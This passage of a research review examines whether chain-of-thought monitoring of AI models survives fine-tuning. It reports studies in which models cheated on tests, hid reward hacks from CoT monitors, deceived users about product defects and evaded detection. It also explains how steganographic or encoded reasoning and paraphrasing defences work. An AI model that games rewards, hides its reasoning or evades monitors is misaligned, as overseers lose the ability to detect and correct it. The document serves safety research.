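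METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) tested necessity on a larger scale. METR gave three models maths problems they had failed in all ten attempts, along with a clue to the answer, so a correct answer meant the model had used the clue. It wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty and classed a clue as requiring a CoT if the model gave the clue's solution a probability of 1% or less when it had to answer immediately. In 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found three in which the model plausibly neither showed its working nor mentioned the clue.

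METR also built a detector that saw the problem and the CoT but not the clue. It caught 99.3% of clue use and correctly classified 96.2% of runs without a clue. It did almost as well when the clue was trivial and the CoT unfaithful, so a rationalising CoT can still reveal a lot. The experimental design probably helped, because METR used an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on clues and took the clue-free runs from easier problems, which the models could sometimes solve unaided.

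Dhoot's replication covered 11 models from six families. He kept only questions that a model could usually answer correctly, because a model that doesn't know the answer may pick the hinted option by chance. With simple hints, every model's rate of following the hint without disclosing it exceeded the no-hint baseline, by between 3 percentage points (GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron3-120B) and 38 (GPT-5.5). With complex hints, the largest excess was 5 points, for Qwen3-32B. As Dhoot acknowledges, these results can't show whether a model is unable to follow a complex hint secretly or is able to but tends not to.

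He therefore measured necessity directly, as a model's accuracy at deciphering a hint with a CoT minus its accuracy when forced to answer immediately. The result depended on the model as much as on the puzzle. Most models needed a CoT to multiply large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. Almost all models solved short logic puzzles without a CoT, but GPT-OSS-120B and OLMo3-32B needed one. A safety argument that relies on the CoT being necessary therefore has to be made for a specific model.

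Surprisingly, models in the same experiment mostly worked through these hints in the text, even when they could have deciphered them silently. No combination of model and puzzle had a concealment rate above 30%. Dhoot suspects that post-training taught the models to reason openly, and warns that they could stop if someone optimised them against a monitor. The bank's monitor may therefore work partly because of a habit that the model can lose without getting worse at its job.

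### When the text is needed but the reason is missing

A model can need a CoT to reach its answer without needing it for the thing the monitor is looking for. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) showed this with medical diagnosis. Qwen3-8B had to choose among ten thyroid conditions from laboratory values and other facts about a patient. The team ran an intervention evaluation, generating thousands of CoTs with and without a given fact in the prompt. They kept only cases where the model, without a CoT, had less than a 1% chance of giving the diagnosis it gave with one.

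The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and an entry labelled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. A judge model checked the reasoning for any use of these facts and found almost none. The model could not have reached the diagnosis before writing, so rationalisation can't explain the omission.

Bürger and colleagues tested whether the model used the CoT to interpret the laboratory values and then took the patient's sex into account in the last forward pass. They took CoTs written without the fact in the prompt, found the point where the answer had settled, and added the fact to the prompt while holding the CoT fixed. This shifted the answer by only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence must therefore have come through the CoT, apparently by biasing what the model wrote without being stated as a reason.

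The facts in this study were harmless, the largest model tested had 31 billion parameters, and the method assumes that the CoT should mention anything that clearly affects the answer. Even so, the study is a serious objection to the simple rule that hard tasks are safe to monitor. Bürger and colleagues suggest that monitoring becomes reliable when the model must devote many consecutive forward passes to what is being monitored. This would fit METR's results, since a model that has to decipher a difficult clue does so at some length in its text. A learned preference for one supplier's software would probably behave more like the patient's sex. If the bank's training data contained such a preference, it could affect a long and necessary CoT without being given as a reason.

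### Information the text contains and information a monitor can use

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, put the problem in terms of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If the CoT and the output have no mutual information once the prompt is known, then reading the CoT can't help anyone predict what the model will do. Some mutual information is therefore necessary for monitoring. It isn't sufficient, because it may concern the wrong feature of the output. For any property that depends only on the prompt and output, such as whether an edit cheats,

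I(output; CoT) = I(property; CoT) + I(output; CoT, given the property)

with the prompt known throughout. Suppose the refund agent's CoT reveals which of four equally likely files it will edit, which is 2 bits of information, while the agent cheats in half of its runs whichever file it picks. All 2 bits belong to the last term. The CoT says a lot about the edit and nothing about cheating, and even a perfect monitor would have to guess.

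Anwar and colleagues also proved that reading the CoT can raise a monitor's accuracy by at most √(2I) over reading the prompt alone, where I is the information the CoT carries about the monitored property, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If the CoT carries 0.02 nats about cheating, reading it can raise accuracy by at most 20 percentage points. When a model needs its CoT to produce an output, the two always share some mutual information, but none of it has to concern the monitored property. The thyroid cases look like an example of this.

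Real monitors also fall short of the perfect one for two reasons. The first is an information gap, where the monitor misjudges what the model will do after writing a given CoT. The second is elicitation error, where the monitor would fail to recognise the misbehaviour even if it knew the output, for example because a plausible excuse distracts it. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to cause more of the shortfall in current models.

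Fine-tuning could widen the information gap without removing any information from the CoT. If an adapter gives the model a private shorthand, the CoT may determine its actions as closely as before, but the bank's monitor, which has had no exposure to the shorthand, will predict them less well. In theory, using the tuned model as its own monitor closes this gap, since nothing can predict the model's outputs better than the model itself. The tuned model would still have to recognise and report misbehaviour. Developers could also try to repair monitorability by rewarding mutual information during training.

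### Four kinds of hidden reasoning

An unfaithful CoT is the least demanding for a model. The refund agent's false story about old order formats plays no part in the model's real reasoning, so the model can include the story whenever that reasoning is short enough to do without writing it down.

A model that hides a message in ordinary-looking text only has to write down something it already knows. Encoded reasoning doesn't have to look ordinary, but the model has to compute in the unreadable form. Steganographic reasoning requires both disguise and computation. The model has to write convincing text about one subject, record the intermediate results of another computation in it, and use those results to work out the next step.

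*Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues, 2025) found that models penalised for certain wording in their CoTs could learn to express the same reasoning in a form that a simple monitor missed. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) found that steganographic reasoning was much harder to learn than hidden messages or encoded reasoning, but not impossible.

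No theorem rules out steganographic reasoning, so the only protection against it is that it is difficult. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that transformers can in principle support steganographic computation that nobody could detect, and they expect that fine-tuning a model to do it would eventually work. The serial argument doesn't rule this out, because the computation would still pass through the text, as that argument requires.

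A model can also use text just as room to compute. Each extra token gives a transformer another position at which to work in parallel, whatever its content, though the limit on serial steps still applies. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) found that irrelevant text raised accuracy on synthetic tasks by up to 13 percentage points in some of the 13 models tested, but neither reinforcement learning nor supervised fine-tuning produced a benefit that persisted at test time. Such computation does leave traces in a model's internal states, from which *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, 2026) recovered 82% to 94% of the intermediate values in two open models.

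### Why paraphrasing removes some codes

The standard defence against steganographic reasoning comes from *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023), which uses the term "encoded reasoning" for reasoning concealed in ordinary-looking text. Roger and Greenblatt first showed that the threat was possible by using OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5-Turbo to carry one intermediate result in a simple code they supplied. Without appearing to have worked out the user's political views, the tuned model gave answers that matched them 80% of the time, compared with 54% for a version trained to answer directly. However, the model failed to learn the code properly in two of the six training runs, and passing along a single result is much easier than hiding a long computation.

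Their defence is to have a second, trusted model rewrite the CoT in different words before the first model continues from it. A step can usually be phrased in many equally good ways, so the choice of phrasing can carry coded information. The paraphraser chooses a new phrasing without access to the code, so that information is lost. Plainly stated reasoning survives because the paraphraser preserves the meaning. If the first model was relying on the code, its performance should fall.

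Roger and Greenblatt tested how much hidden information survives paraphrasing. They hid random strings of bits in answers to general instructions and maths questions, had GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrase the answers, and tried to recover the strings. They deliberately used stronger hiding methods than they thought models of the time could manage. Some methods carried many bits per answer before paraphrasing, but almost all carried less than 2 bits per answer afterwards, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. Three bits are enough to pick one of eight options, so a long CoT could still convey a small decision, but hardly the reasoning needed for a complicated plan.

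Paraphrasing reduced quality only slightly on the maths questions. On the general instructions, where exact wording matters more, scores fell by 8%. The method also fails when the hidden message is encoded in the content rather than the wording. A model can encode a message in its choice of example or in the order of two function calls, and a faithful paraphrase preserves both. The paraphraser has to be weak enough to trust, so it may not know whether it can safely swap the function calls. The refund agent works with this kind of content.

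Paraphrasing also doesn't make an unfaithful CoT more faithful. Rewriting the story about old order formats gives the same false story in new words. The results of paraphrasing tests also need careful interpretation, since a model may do worse simply because the rewritten text is unlike anything it would have written.

### What an adapter would have to learn

How easily an adapter could hide a model's reasoning depends mainly on whether it has to make an existing behaviour more common or teach a new skill. Models already leave reasons out of their CoTs. If some of a model's successful attempts omit the reason and the reward favours those attempts, reinforcement learning could make omission the norm with a small change to the weights. Steganographic reasoning rarely or never occurs in successful attempts, so reinforcement learning has little to build on. The results of Schulz and colleagues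 and of Baherwani and colleagues are consistent with this.

A rank-32 adapter spread over every layer is small compared with the model, but the claim that it is too small to hold a new skill is still a conjecture. In 2023, Roger and Greenblatt taught a model a simple code through a commercial fine-tuning service.

If the conjecture is right, the accuracy tests that deployers already run would catch some harmful adapters and miss others. If an adapter strips out reasoning the model needs for its task, accuracy should drop and the bank would notice. But the tests would miss an adapter that strips out only the reasons for short decisions, such as the refund agent's decision to cheat, because removing those doesn't reduce accuracy.

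Fine-tuning may also change which reasoning a model has to write down, just as newer base models can do more without a CoT. The bank can check this by running Dhoot's subtraction (accuracy with a CoT minus accuracy when the model must answer at once) before and after training. Suppose the original model scores 90% with a CoT and 30% without, and the tuned model scores 90% and 70%. The tuned model now needs its CoT for far fewer of these questions. On the others, the architecture doesn't require it to write its reasoning down, though it may still do so.

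## Experiments that train against a monitor

A model trained against a monitor can earn its reward by no longer misbehaving or by no longer mentioning the misbehaviour in its chain of thought. When researchers trained several models this way, the models usually did some of both, and concealment became the main response as training continued.

### OpenAI's coding agent

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga et al., March 2025) reports what happened when OpenAI trained a coding agent against its own monitor.

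OpenAI began with a monitor that worked well. While the company was training what was then its most advanced reasoning model, the model started reward hacking, or earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. It found two ways to pass coding tests without doing the work, and both spread to nearly every training task. A simple text search could find both hacks afterwards, so the team knew how many its monitors had missed. GPT-4o caught 95% of the hacks when it read the CoT along with the actions, and 60% when it saw only the actions and outputs.

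For the training experiment, the team used a less advanced agent. In each task, the agent received a small codebase with some failing tests and was rewarded if all the tests passed. It could change the tests, but the team told it not to. A run counted as cheating if the final code passed the tests only with the agent's changes to them. This definition depends only on actions, so it would still work if the CoT stopped being informative. The monitor was again GPT-4o, but it now saw only the CoT.

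One agent was rewarded only for passing the tests. It cheated openly, and more often as training went on, and by the halfway point the monitor's recall was close to 100%. Another agent had to pass the tests without triggering the monitor. Throughout training, it wrote more genuine solutions than the first agent and cheated less overall. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor's recall fell to almost zero. In a typical run, its CoT discussed possible fixes and files worth checking, and then the agent changed a test to make it pass.

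Baker and colleagues also let each agent retry a task up to 32 times until the monitor accepted a solution. Early on, the agent trained against the monitor gave more genuine solutions than the other agent, and its accepted solutions were no more likely to be cheats. About a quarter of the way through training, its rate of accepted cheats began to climb quickly, while the other agent's stayed low. Stopping just before that rise would have produced a more capable agent that was just as safe. But a trainer would need an independent count of cheating to know when to stop, and the team had one only because it had built the tasks for this purpose. The monitor's reports can't supply that count, because they look the same whether the agent has stopped cheating or stopped mentioning it.

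The cheating in this experiment, like the refund agent's, was a short decision that is easy to leave out of the CoT. A monitor that also saw the edits would have caught it. Baker and colleagues acknowledge both points and add that more complex hacks may be much harder to carry out without open reasoning. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about long schemes.

### Penalising only the answer

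*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori and colleagues, ICLR 2026) found that penalising only bad outputs can obfuscate the CoT, even if developers take the precaution of hiding it from the grader, and identified two mechanisms.

One is generalisation. A model that learns to make its answers look safe may start to make its CoTs look safe too, as Korbak and colleagues had warned. If a grader penalises the refund agent for telling customers about its special cases, the agent may learn to stop mentioning them anywhere, including in its CoT.

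The other mechanism arises because the CoT comes before the answer, and an innocent-looking CoT makes an innocent-looking answer more likely. Suppose the refund agent writes a candid CoT in half of its runs and a bland one in the rest. Its final message admits the shortcut 60% of the time after a candid CoT and 20% of the time after a bland one. A grader that reads only the final message and penalises admissions will penalise candid runs three times as often as bland ones. Reinforcement learning normally changes the probability of the whole attempt, including the CoT, so bland CoTs become more common even though the grader never reads them.

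Drori and colleagues introduced a mitigation for each mechanism. Compared with regular training, the mitigations gave a Pareto improvement in monitorability and task performance, meaning that neither had to get worse for the other to get better. This doesn't show that the CoT stayed as revealing as it would have been without an output penalty. In principle, a trainer could weaken the first mechanism by using separate weights for the CoT and the answer, and the second by letting the output penalty adjust only the answer's tokens. A customer using a standard training script probably wouldn't do either.

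### Four reward schemes on small open models

OpenAI's agent was private, but Anwar and colleagues ran similar experiments on open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They gave each of three tasks a loophole:

- In the coding task, the model saw two tests for a short Python problem, and passing those two earned the reward. A third, hidden test showed whether the solution was general.
- In the mathematics task, the checker accepted the correct answer or any negative number.
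- In the Lean task, the model translated a theorem into Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Any statement that compiled earned the reward, even a trivial one unrelated to the theorem.

The main runs trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, with another Qwen model of the same size as the monitor. The monitor read the problem and the CoT but not the answer. The team compared four reward schemes.

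| Reward | Cheating | Monitor accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Task score alone | Became common on all three tasks | Fell sharply on mathematics and Lean |
| Task score, plus a bonus when the monitor reports no cheating | Grew more slowly, but the model still learned it | Lower still on all three tasks |
| Both of these, plus mutual information between CoT and output | Disappeared on coding, never emerged on mathematics, lower but still present on Lean | High on coding and mathematics, less steady on Lean |
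| Task score and no-cheating bonus, plus a bonus when the monitor's verdict is correct | Low on coding and mathematics | High on coding and mathematics |

The result for the task score alone is surprising because that reward did not penalise an honest CoT. Anwar and colleagues take it as evidence that obfuscation can arise without any pressure on the CoT. But accuracy, like F1, depends on how often the model cheats, so it is a poor measure for this comparison. A monitor with a recall of 20% and a specificity of 90% is right 83% of the time if the model cheats in 10% of its runs, but only 27% of the time if it cheats in 90%. Accuracy can therefore fall sharply even if the CoT reveals each cheat as clearly as before.

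Mutual information fell too, but it would also fall if the model gave the same trivial answer every time. The CoTs are better evidence because they read like genuine attempts, with correct intermediate steps, but the answers then used the loophole. The monitor misses the cheating whether training made the model less candid or taught it a cheat it never had any reason to mention, and it isn't clear which happened.

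When the team added the no-cheating bonus on the coding task, the model cheated less for about 400 of the 1,500 steps. It then learned to get past the monitor and went back to cheating. OpenAI saw the same pattern, and this experiment shows it in a model that anyone can download.

This pressure also made the CoTs look better. The team scored the final models with the legibility and coverage prompt from Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues. Compared with training on the task score alone, adding the no-cheating bonus raised coverage from 0.81 to 1.67 out of 4 on coding and from 2.13 to 3.27 on mathematics, while legibility stayed close to 4. On coding, the models trained with the bonus also wrote longer CoTs than those trained under any other scheme. If the bank had used these scores as its first check, it would have found nothing wrong. The length of the CoTs should not have reassured it either,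 even though longer thinking usually goes with better monitorability.

The outcome also depended on the random seed. In one variant of the mathematics task, the team used a Llama model as the monitor, with instructions that described the loophole, and did three runs that differed only in their seed. In two, cheating stayed low and the model solved far more problems correctly than it did when trained on the task score alone. In the third, cheating spread to nearly every answer and the monitor's accuracy collapsed. A customer would therefore learn little about the next run from one good result.

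These results fit the theory that models can easily leave short decisions out of the CoT. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 69.4% of the coding problems with a CoT and 68.4% without one, so it hardly needed the CoT. The CoT helped more on mathematics, where the model solved 34% of a sample of problems within four attempts with a CoT and 16% without. But choosing a negative number requires no intermediate steps, so the model could still cheat without mentioning it.

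In a fourth task, solving simple equations, the monitor's target was the working itself. Anwar and colleagues rewarded models for giving correct answers while making the monitor expect wrong ones. A 3-billion-parameter model did this mostly by leaving out steps, and its accuracy fell from almost 100% to about 60%. The 7-billion-parameter model could mislead the monitor almost completely and still score well, so an accuracy test that would have revealed the problem in the smaller model might well have missed it in the larger one.

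### An accident at Google

Google found a similar effect in a training run that it hadn't designed as an experiment. In October 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described how a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally been applied to a model's CoT as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the figures, in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small, and no production model came out of it.

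During training with the penalty, hacking-related terms in the CoT became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions that usually indicate hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so the best possible recall for a monitor that can catch only the hacks a CoT mentions fell from 88.8% to 63.6%.

If the 26% increase also applies to the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The model failed to mention about 11 of the original 100, compared with about 46 of the 126. The number it mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. On this reading, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled and the model used the incriminating words much less often, but it still mentioned most of its hacks.

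In a comparable run after Google had hidden the CoT from the grader, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports the view that the penalty on the CoT caused the drop. Google caused this effect by mistake, and it was milder than the one OpenAI deliberately produced in its experiment, where the monitor missed almost every remaining cheat.

### Is it ever safe to train on a monitor's verdict?

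Many safety researchers conclude from such results that nobody should train on what a monitor finds in the CoT, but others think that goes too far. The essay *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* collects arguments from both sides and tentatively favours some training of this kind.

The case against training against a monitor holds even if obfuscation is unlikely in any particular run. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, argued in 2022 that optimising against a detector of bad thoughts produces some better thoughts and some that are harder to detect. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz calls such training "The Most Forbidden Technique" because developers rely on the detector to find out that something is wrong. Once they have trained on it, a clean report may mean only that the model has learned to evade the detector. The researcher John Wentworth objects even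 to training on outputs, since rewarding outputs that look good also rewards bad behaviour that looks good.

The best case in favour comes from Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, writing about training on a model's internal states. He points out that all training optimises some proxy for the desired behaviour. Developers accept this for outputs, and he sees no fundamental reason to rule it out for internals. He argues that which proxies are safe is an empirical question, and that internals may show things outputs can't, such as whether the model behaved well only because it knew someone was watching. He adds that current models are mostly well behaved after years of training on imperfect proxies, and suggests using strong, varied detectors and keeping some out of training as tests. However, *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) warns that training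 against deception detectors that read internals also risks obfuscation.

The fourth reward scheme in the experiments by Anwar and colleagues rewarded the model when the monitor's verdict was correct, so a model that cheated could gain by admitting it. The monitor stayed accurate on coding and mathematics. A complete ban on training on a monitor's verdict would therefore rule out some training that works. But the scheme requires knowing which runs involved cheating, and a trainer who knew that could usually penalise the cheating directly. Rewarding mutual information needs no labels, but it reduced cheating on Lean without eliminating it.

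Holding back some detectors from training is also of limited help, because OpenAI's agent and Google's model both left their hacks out of the CoT, and a second monitor that reads the CoT can't recover a reason that isn't there. A useful held-back test would have to examine the model's actions. The objectors' case is strongest for an outside customer who has a single grader and no independent record of cheating.

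### How a customer might do it by accident

An outsider could afford to run the experiments on open models. The main runs took between 1,000 and 2,000 training steps. In the Lean experiment, each step used 64 attempts of at most 1,024 tokens, so 1,000 steps would use at most about 65 million tokens. Training on that many tokens would cost about $29 at Thinking Machines Lab's price for Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size, plus the cost of processing the prompts, generating the attempts and running the monitor.

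It's less certain that a small adapter would be enough. One experiment by Anwar and colleagues did train an adapter, through Tinker, but it rewarded informative CoTs rather than innocent-looking ones. They trained GPT-OSS-120B for 500 steps on graduate-level science questions, with a prompt that explained how the mutual-information reward worked and how a model might exploit it. By the end, 26% of CoTs contained the final answer at least twice, compared with 2% under the same prompt with only the task reward. Accuracy was almost the same, at 90.0% and 89.8%. Repeating an answer is harmless, but the comparison shows that training an adapter on a reward computed from the CoT can change how a large model writes without reducing its accuracy.

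A customer could easily apply harmful pressure without meaning to. Suppose the bank trains an agent to repair its payment software. Tests can't measure everything the bank cares about, so it has a second language model grade each run for honesty and good practice. The simplest training script sends the grader the whole transcript, including the CoT. The grader then marks down runs in which the agent talks about getting round a test, as in OpenAI's experiment. Google's staff made much the same mistake even though the company knew the danger.

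The pressure can also come from decisions that don't look like grading:

- The bank may clean its training data by deleting runs whose CoTs mention a shortcut, which leaves the runs that took a shortcut silently.
- It may show the CoT to staff and ask which of two runs they prefer.
- It may repair only the loopholes that its monitor finds, so that the silent hacks keep earning rewards.
- It may penalise long CoTs to save money.

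Baker and colleagues discuss versions of the last three, and expect such indirect pressures to matter less than training directly against a monitor. Customers may also ask for tidier reasoning. Skaf and colleagues warn that customer preferences or regulation could give developers a reason to train away the appearance of harmful intent.

Whether any of this does harm depends on the task, because a model learns to conceal cheating only if cheating is rewarded. The experimenters made sure that it was. OpenAI left the tests editable. Anwar and colleagues first fine-tuned their coding models on examples of cheating, and in their mathematics prompt they told the model that negative answers would receive a higher reward. A model that classifies financial headlines has few opportunities to cheat, while an agent that repairs software has many. Google's run suggests that a loophole doesn't have to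 be planted, since the team found the hacks while analysing an existing run.

The easiest precaution is to remove the CoT from the grader's input. Judging by Google's comparable run, this prevents much of the direct effect, but the mechanisms that Drori and colleagues identified would still operate. Only the customer can do this, because the customer supplies the rewards and a host may be unable to tell whether a grader read the CoT.

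## Experiments with small supervised fine-tuning datasets

Many customers never write a reward or a grader. Instead, they collect examples of the text they want and train the model to imitate them, which is called supervised fine-tuning and is the cheapest kind of training. Experiments published since late 2025 show that this can change what a model writes in its CoT when the examples contain CoTs written in an unusual way, or facts about how the model is monitored. A customer could reasonably expect the CoT to stay as useful to a monitor as before, because supervised fine-tuning doesn't penalize candour.

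### Faithfulness studies from 2024

The earliest experiments used chat models prompted to write out their steps. Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on medical exam questions, common-sense reading questions or school mathematics. They trained a rank-16 adapter for Llama. The training examples gave answers without reasoning, except in mathematics.

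To measure faithfulness, the researchers cut each CoT short after 25%, 50% or 75% of its steps and asked the model to answer from the remaining steps. If the answer usually matches the one from the full CoT, the missing steps probably had little effect on it. They also tried rewording the later steps and replacing them with filler. On average over four datasets, faithfulness fell after fine-tuning, and smaller models trained on questions that need little reasoning tended to lose more. Accuracy with a CoT often fell too, and on school mathematics it fell for all three models, so ordinary testing would have detected part of the damage.

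The loss of faithfulness may be less worrying than it sounds. Fine-tuning on bare answers trains a model to answer without writing out its reasoning. If the model can then answer after a quarter of its reasoning steps, it depends less on its CoT, but the CoT it does write may be as informative to a monitor as before.

Earlier that year, Ley, Tanneru and colleagues tried to raise faithfulness by fine-tuning models on the CoTs that scored best on a similar truncation test (*On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, 2024). The gains were marginal and did not carry over to other benchmarks. The two results suggest that fine-tuning lowers faithfulness more easily than it raises it. But neither study involved a monitor, or a model that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, so they are weak evidence about how fine-tuning would affect a model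 such as GLM-5.3.

### Instructions about the form of the CoT

In *ReasonIF*, Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) at Together AI and Stanford University wanted reasoning models to follow instructions about their CoTs. They considered this useful to customers, who might want the reasoning in French, within a word budget, or in JSON, a structured format that a program can check. The ReasonIF benchmark pairs 300 questions with instructions of these three kinds and three others: write in capitals, use no commas, and end with a set disclaimer.

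Six open models followed an average of 15.6% of the instructions when these applied to the CoT and 57.3% when they applied to the main response. None produced a CoT in JSON or in capitals when asked.

Kwon and colleagues then edited some of GPT-OSS-20B's CoTs to comply with instructions, and trained the model on 238 of these examples. Compliance rose from 11% to 27%, and accuracy fell from 77% to 73%. After another 715 examples, compliance reached 44% and accuracy fell to 68%. With 300 questions, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so the four-point drop may be noise, but the nine-point drop probably isn't. Kwon and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting, since the training examples had little in common with the test questions.

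They had trained all the model's weights, on a machine with eight data-centre processors, and had tested it on the same six kinds of instruction used in training. Their result therefore did not show whether training a small adapter would be enough, or whether the skill would extend to unfamiliar instructions.

### What 240 examples changed

METR addressed both points in an April 2026 study led by Kei Nishimura-Gasparian. It trained a rank-32 adapter for each of four open models (GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B) on examples prepared much as Kwon and colleagues prepared theirs. METR took its main results after training each model on 240 examples, or between 100,000 and 300,000 tokens. At Thinking Machines Lab's price for GPT-OSS-120B, training on 300,000 tokens costs about 22 cents, excluding the cost of preparing the examples.

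The test used CoT-Control, a separate suite with instructions such as avoiding a given word or repeating a given sentence. Average compliance across the four models rose from 2.9% to 8.8%, or from about 26 to about 79 of the 900 test prompts. One CoT-Control instruction, to write in capitals, is nearly the same as one in ReasonIF. Excluding it reduces the average gain only from 5.9 percentage points to 5.0, so most of the improvement was on instructions that the models had not been trained on. However, the two suites are built alike, and Nishimura-Gasparian warns that they may be more similar than they look.

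All four models improved, and the GPT-OSS models improved more than the Qwen models. Larger models may have gained slightly more than smaller ones, but four models are too few to be sure. The gains varied widely by instruction. They were largest for changing letter case, leaving out certain words and adding supplied sentences, while the models became less likely to follow an instruction to ignore the question. Both before and after training, the two GPT-OSS models generally followed instructions less often when set to reason for longer. A deployer that runs its model at low reasoning effort to save money would therefore be using the setting at which the model is most controllable.

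Fine-tuning had mixed effects on accuracy. METR measured accuracy while the models were also trying to follow an instruction about their CoTs, which is harder than answering alone. In one transcript, the tuned GPT-OSS-120B followed an instruction to put "meow" between its words and did no coherent reasoning. The bank's tests would contain no such instructions, so we can't tell from METR's figures whether one of these adapters would pass them.

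The tuned models also commented less on their instructions, because the training examples contained no such comments. In METR's earlier experiment, some models revealed their plan to disguise their reasoning by writing it out while commenting on their instructions. A tuned model might not write out such a plan, which would leave a monitor with less evidence, but METR hasn't tested this.

No monitor read any of the CoTs in the study, and Nishimura-Gasparian says that it did not show a loss of monitorability. A model can follow an instruction about its CoT and still reveal everything a monitor needs. METR told the original and fine-tuned versions of GPT-OSS-20B to solve a problem on Heisenberg's uncertainty principle without using the word "uncertainty", and both avoided the word by not naming the principle. A monitor could presumably still have followed the physics. METR planned to test monitorability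 in later work but does not appear to have published that work yet.

Another caveat applies less to third parties. Nishimura-Gasparian thinks leading AI companies are unlikely to train their models directly to follow instructions about their CoTs, which makes the experiment somewhat unrealistic. But a customer of a fine-tuning service might well train a model this way, and Kwon and colleagues give several good commercial reasons for doing so. If the bank wanted CoTs in a fixed format for its auditors, it might prepare a few hundred edited examples much like METR's.

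### Why so little training was enough

Two hundred and forty examples seem too few to teach a difficult new skill. Nishimura-Gasparian suggests that the models could already control their CoTs to some extent and that training drew this ability out.

Van Deventer and colleagues later found support for this without training any models. Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B start their CoTs with one of two stock words with more than 99.99% probability, so a CoT that must be in capitals or start each sentence with a marker usually fails at the first word. When the researchers blocked these two openings, average compliance rose from 8% to 25% for Qwen3-32B and from 3% to 23% for OLMo-3.1-32B.

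An adapter might work partly by weakening this habit. That can't explain the whole effect, because METR found some of its largest gains on word avoidance, and Van Deventer and colleagues found that supplying a compliant opening helped comparatively little on that task.

Changing the weights may also have broader effects than changing the prompt. OpenAI used an automated search to find prompts that made models more controllable, but the improvements transferred poorly to new types of instruction, whereas those from METR's fine-tuning did transfer.

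If models already have this ability, training unrelated to CoT instructions might also bring it out. METR considers this plausible. It notes that controllability rose from 2.6% in GPT-5 to 6.0% in GPT-5.1 and 15.4% in GPT-5.2, and that OpenAI apparently isn't sure why. In November, OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can both increase controllability. Customers use both methods when they fine-tune open models.

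### Documents that describe a monitor

METR's adapters made CoTs easier to control but gave the models no reason to hide anything. In a 2026 study of eight models, Haskins, Chughtai and Engels added such a reason through synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on invented documents so that it behaves as if it knew what they describe.

They began by training each model on documents that taught it to conceal known product defects from users. They then trained two further versions of each model. The behaviour-only version got more documents of the same kind. The monitor-aware version instead got documents explaining that a CoT monitor looked for signs of concealment and that detection led to shutdown. Both versions saw the same number of documents, and none contained an example of a CoT. Any change in how the monitor-aware version reasoned therefore had to come from what it had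 read about the monitor.

In all eight models, the monitor-aware version deceived users without being caught more often than the behaviour-only version did. These are the results for GPT-OSS-120B:

| Outcome | Behaviour-only | Monitor-aware |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive and detected, share of all responses | 44.7% | 12.0% |
| Deceptive and undetected, share of all responses | 1.7% | 25.7% |
| Deceptive and undetected, share of responses where a defect was present | 3.1% | 50.9% |

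The last two rows count the same failures but divide by different totals. The rise from 3.1% to 50.9% covers only the scenarios that involved a defect, which were about half of the test. The rise from 1.7% to 25.7% also includes scenarios where the model had nothing to conceal, so it depends on the mix of scenarios. A company whose products were mostly sound would see a rate much lower than 25.7%.

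The monitor's recall has to be calculated from the first two rows. The behaviour-only version was deceptive in 46.4% of all responses and the monitor caught deception in 44.7%, a recall of 96%. The monitor-aware version was deceptive in 37.7% and the monitor caught deception in 12.0%, a recall of 32%. So learning about the monitor made the model somewhat less deceptive and much harder to catch. OpenAI saw the same combination when it trained its coding agent against a monitor.

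A separate team, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), reproduced the effect in *Monitorability Is Trainable*. They used the same training method on GPT-OSS-120B and got a model that denied the defect in 55.6% of responses where one was present. Their monitor caught 39.5% of those denials, so about 34% of the responses to defect scenarios were undetected denials, compared with 50.9% in the original study. They later reversed most of the damage with further training.

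The untuned GPT-OSS-120B denied defects in only 0.7% of such responses, too few for a useful estimate of recall. Training on the documents had produced both the deception and its concealment. These experiments therefore compare two fine-tuned models, and they can't show how much an adapter would reduce recall on misbehaviour already present in the original model.

### How the monitor-aware models hid their reasoning

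A model could evade a CoT monitor by answering without reasoning. Haskins and colleagues tested this by turning reasoning off. Without a CoT, the behaviour-only version of GPT-OSS-120B deceived in 10.5% of responses and the monitor-aware version in 16.6%. With its CoT, the monitor-aware version deceived undetected in 25.7% of responses, so the CoT was apparently helping it deceive even though the monitor did not flag the text.

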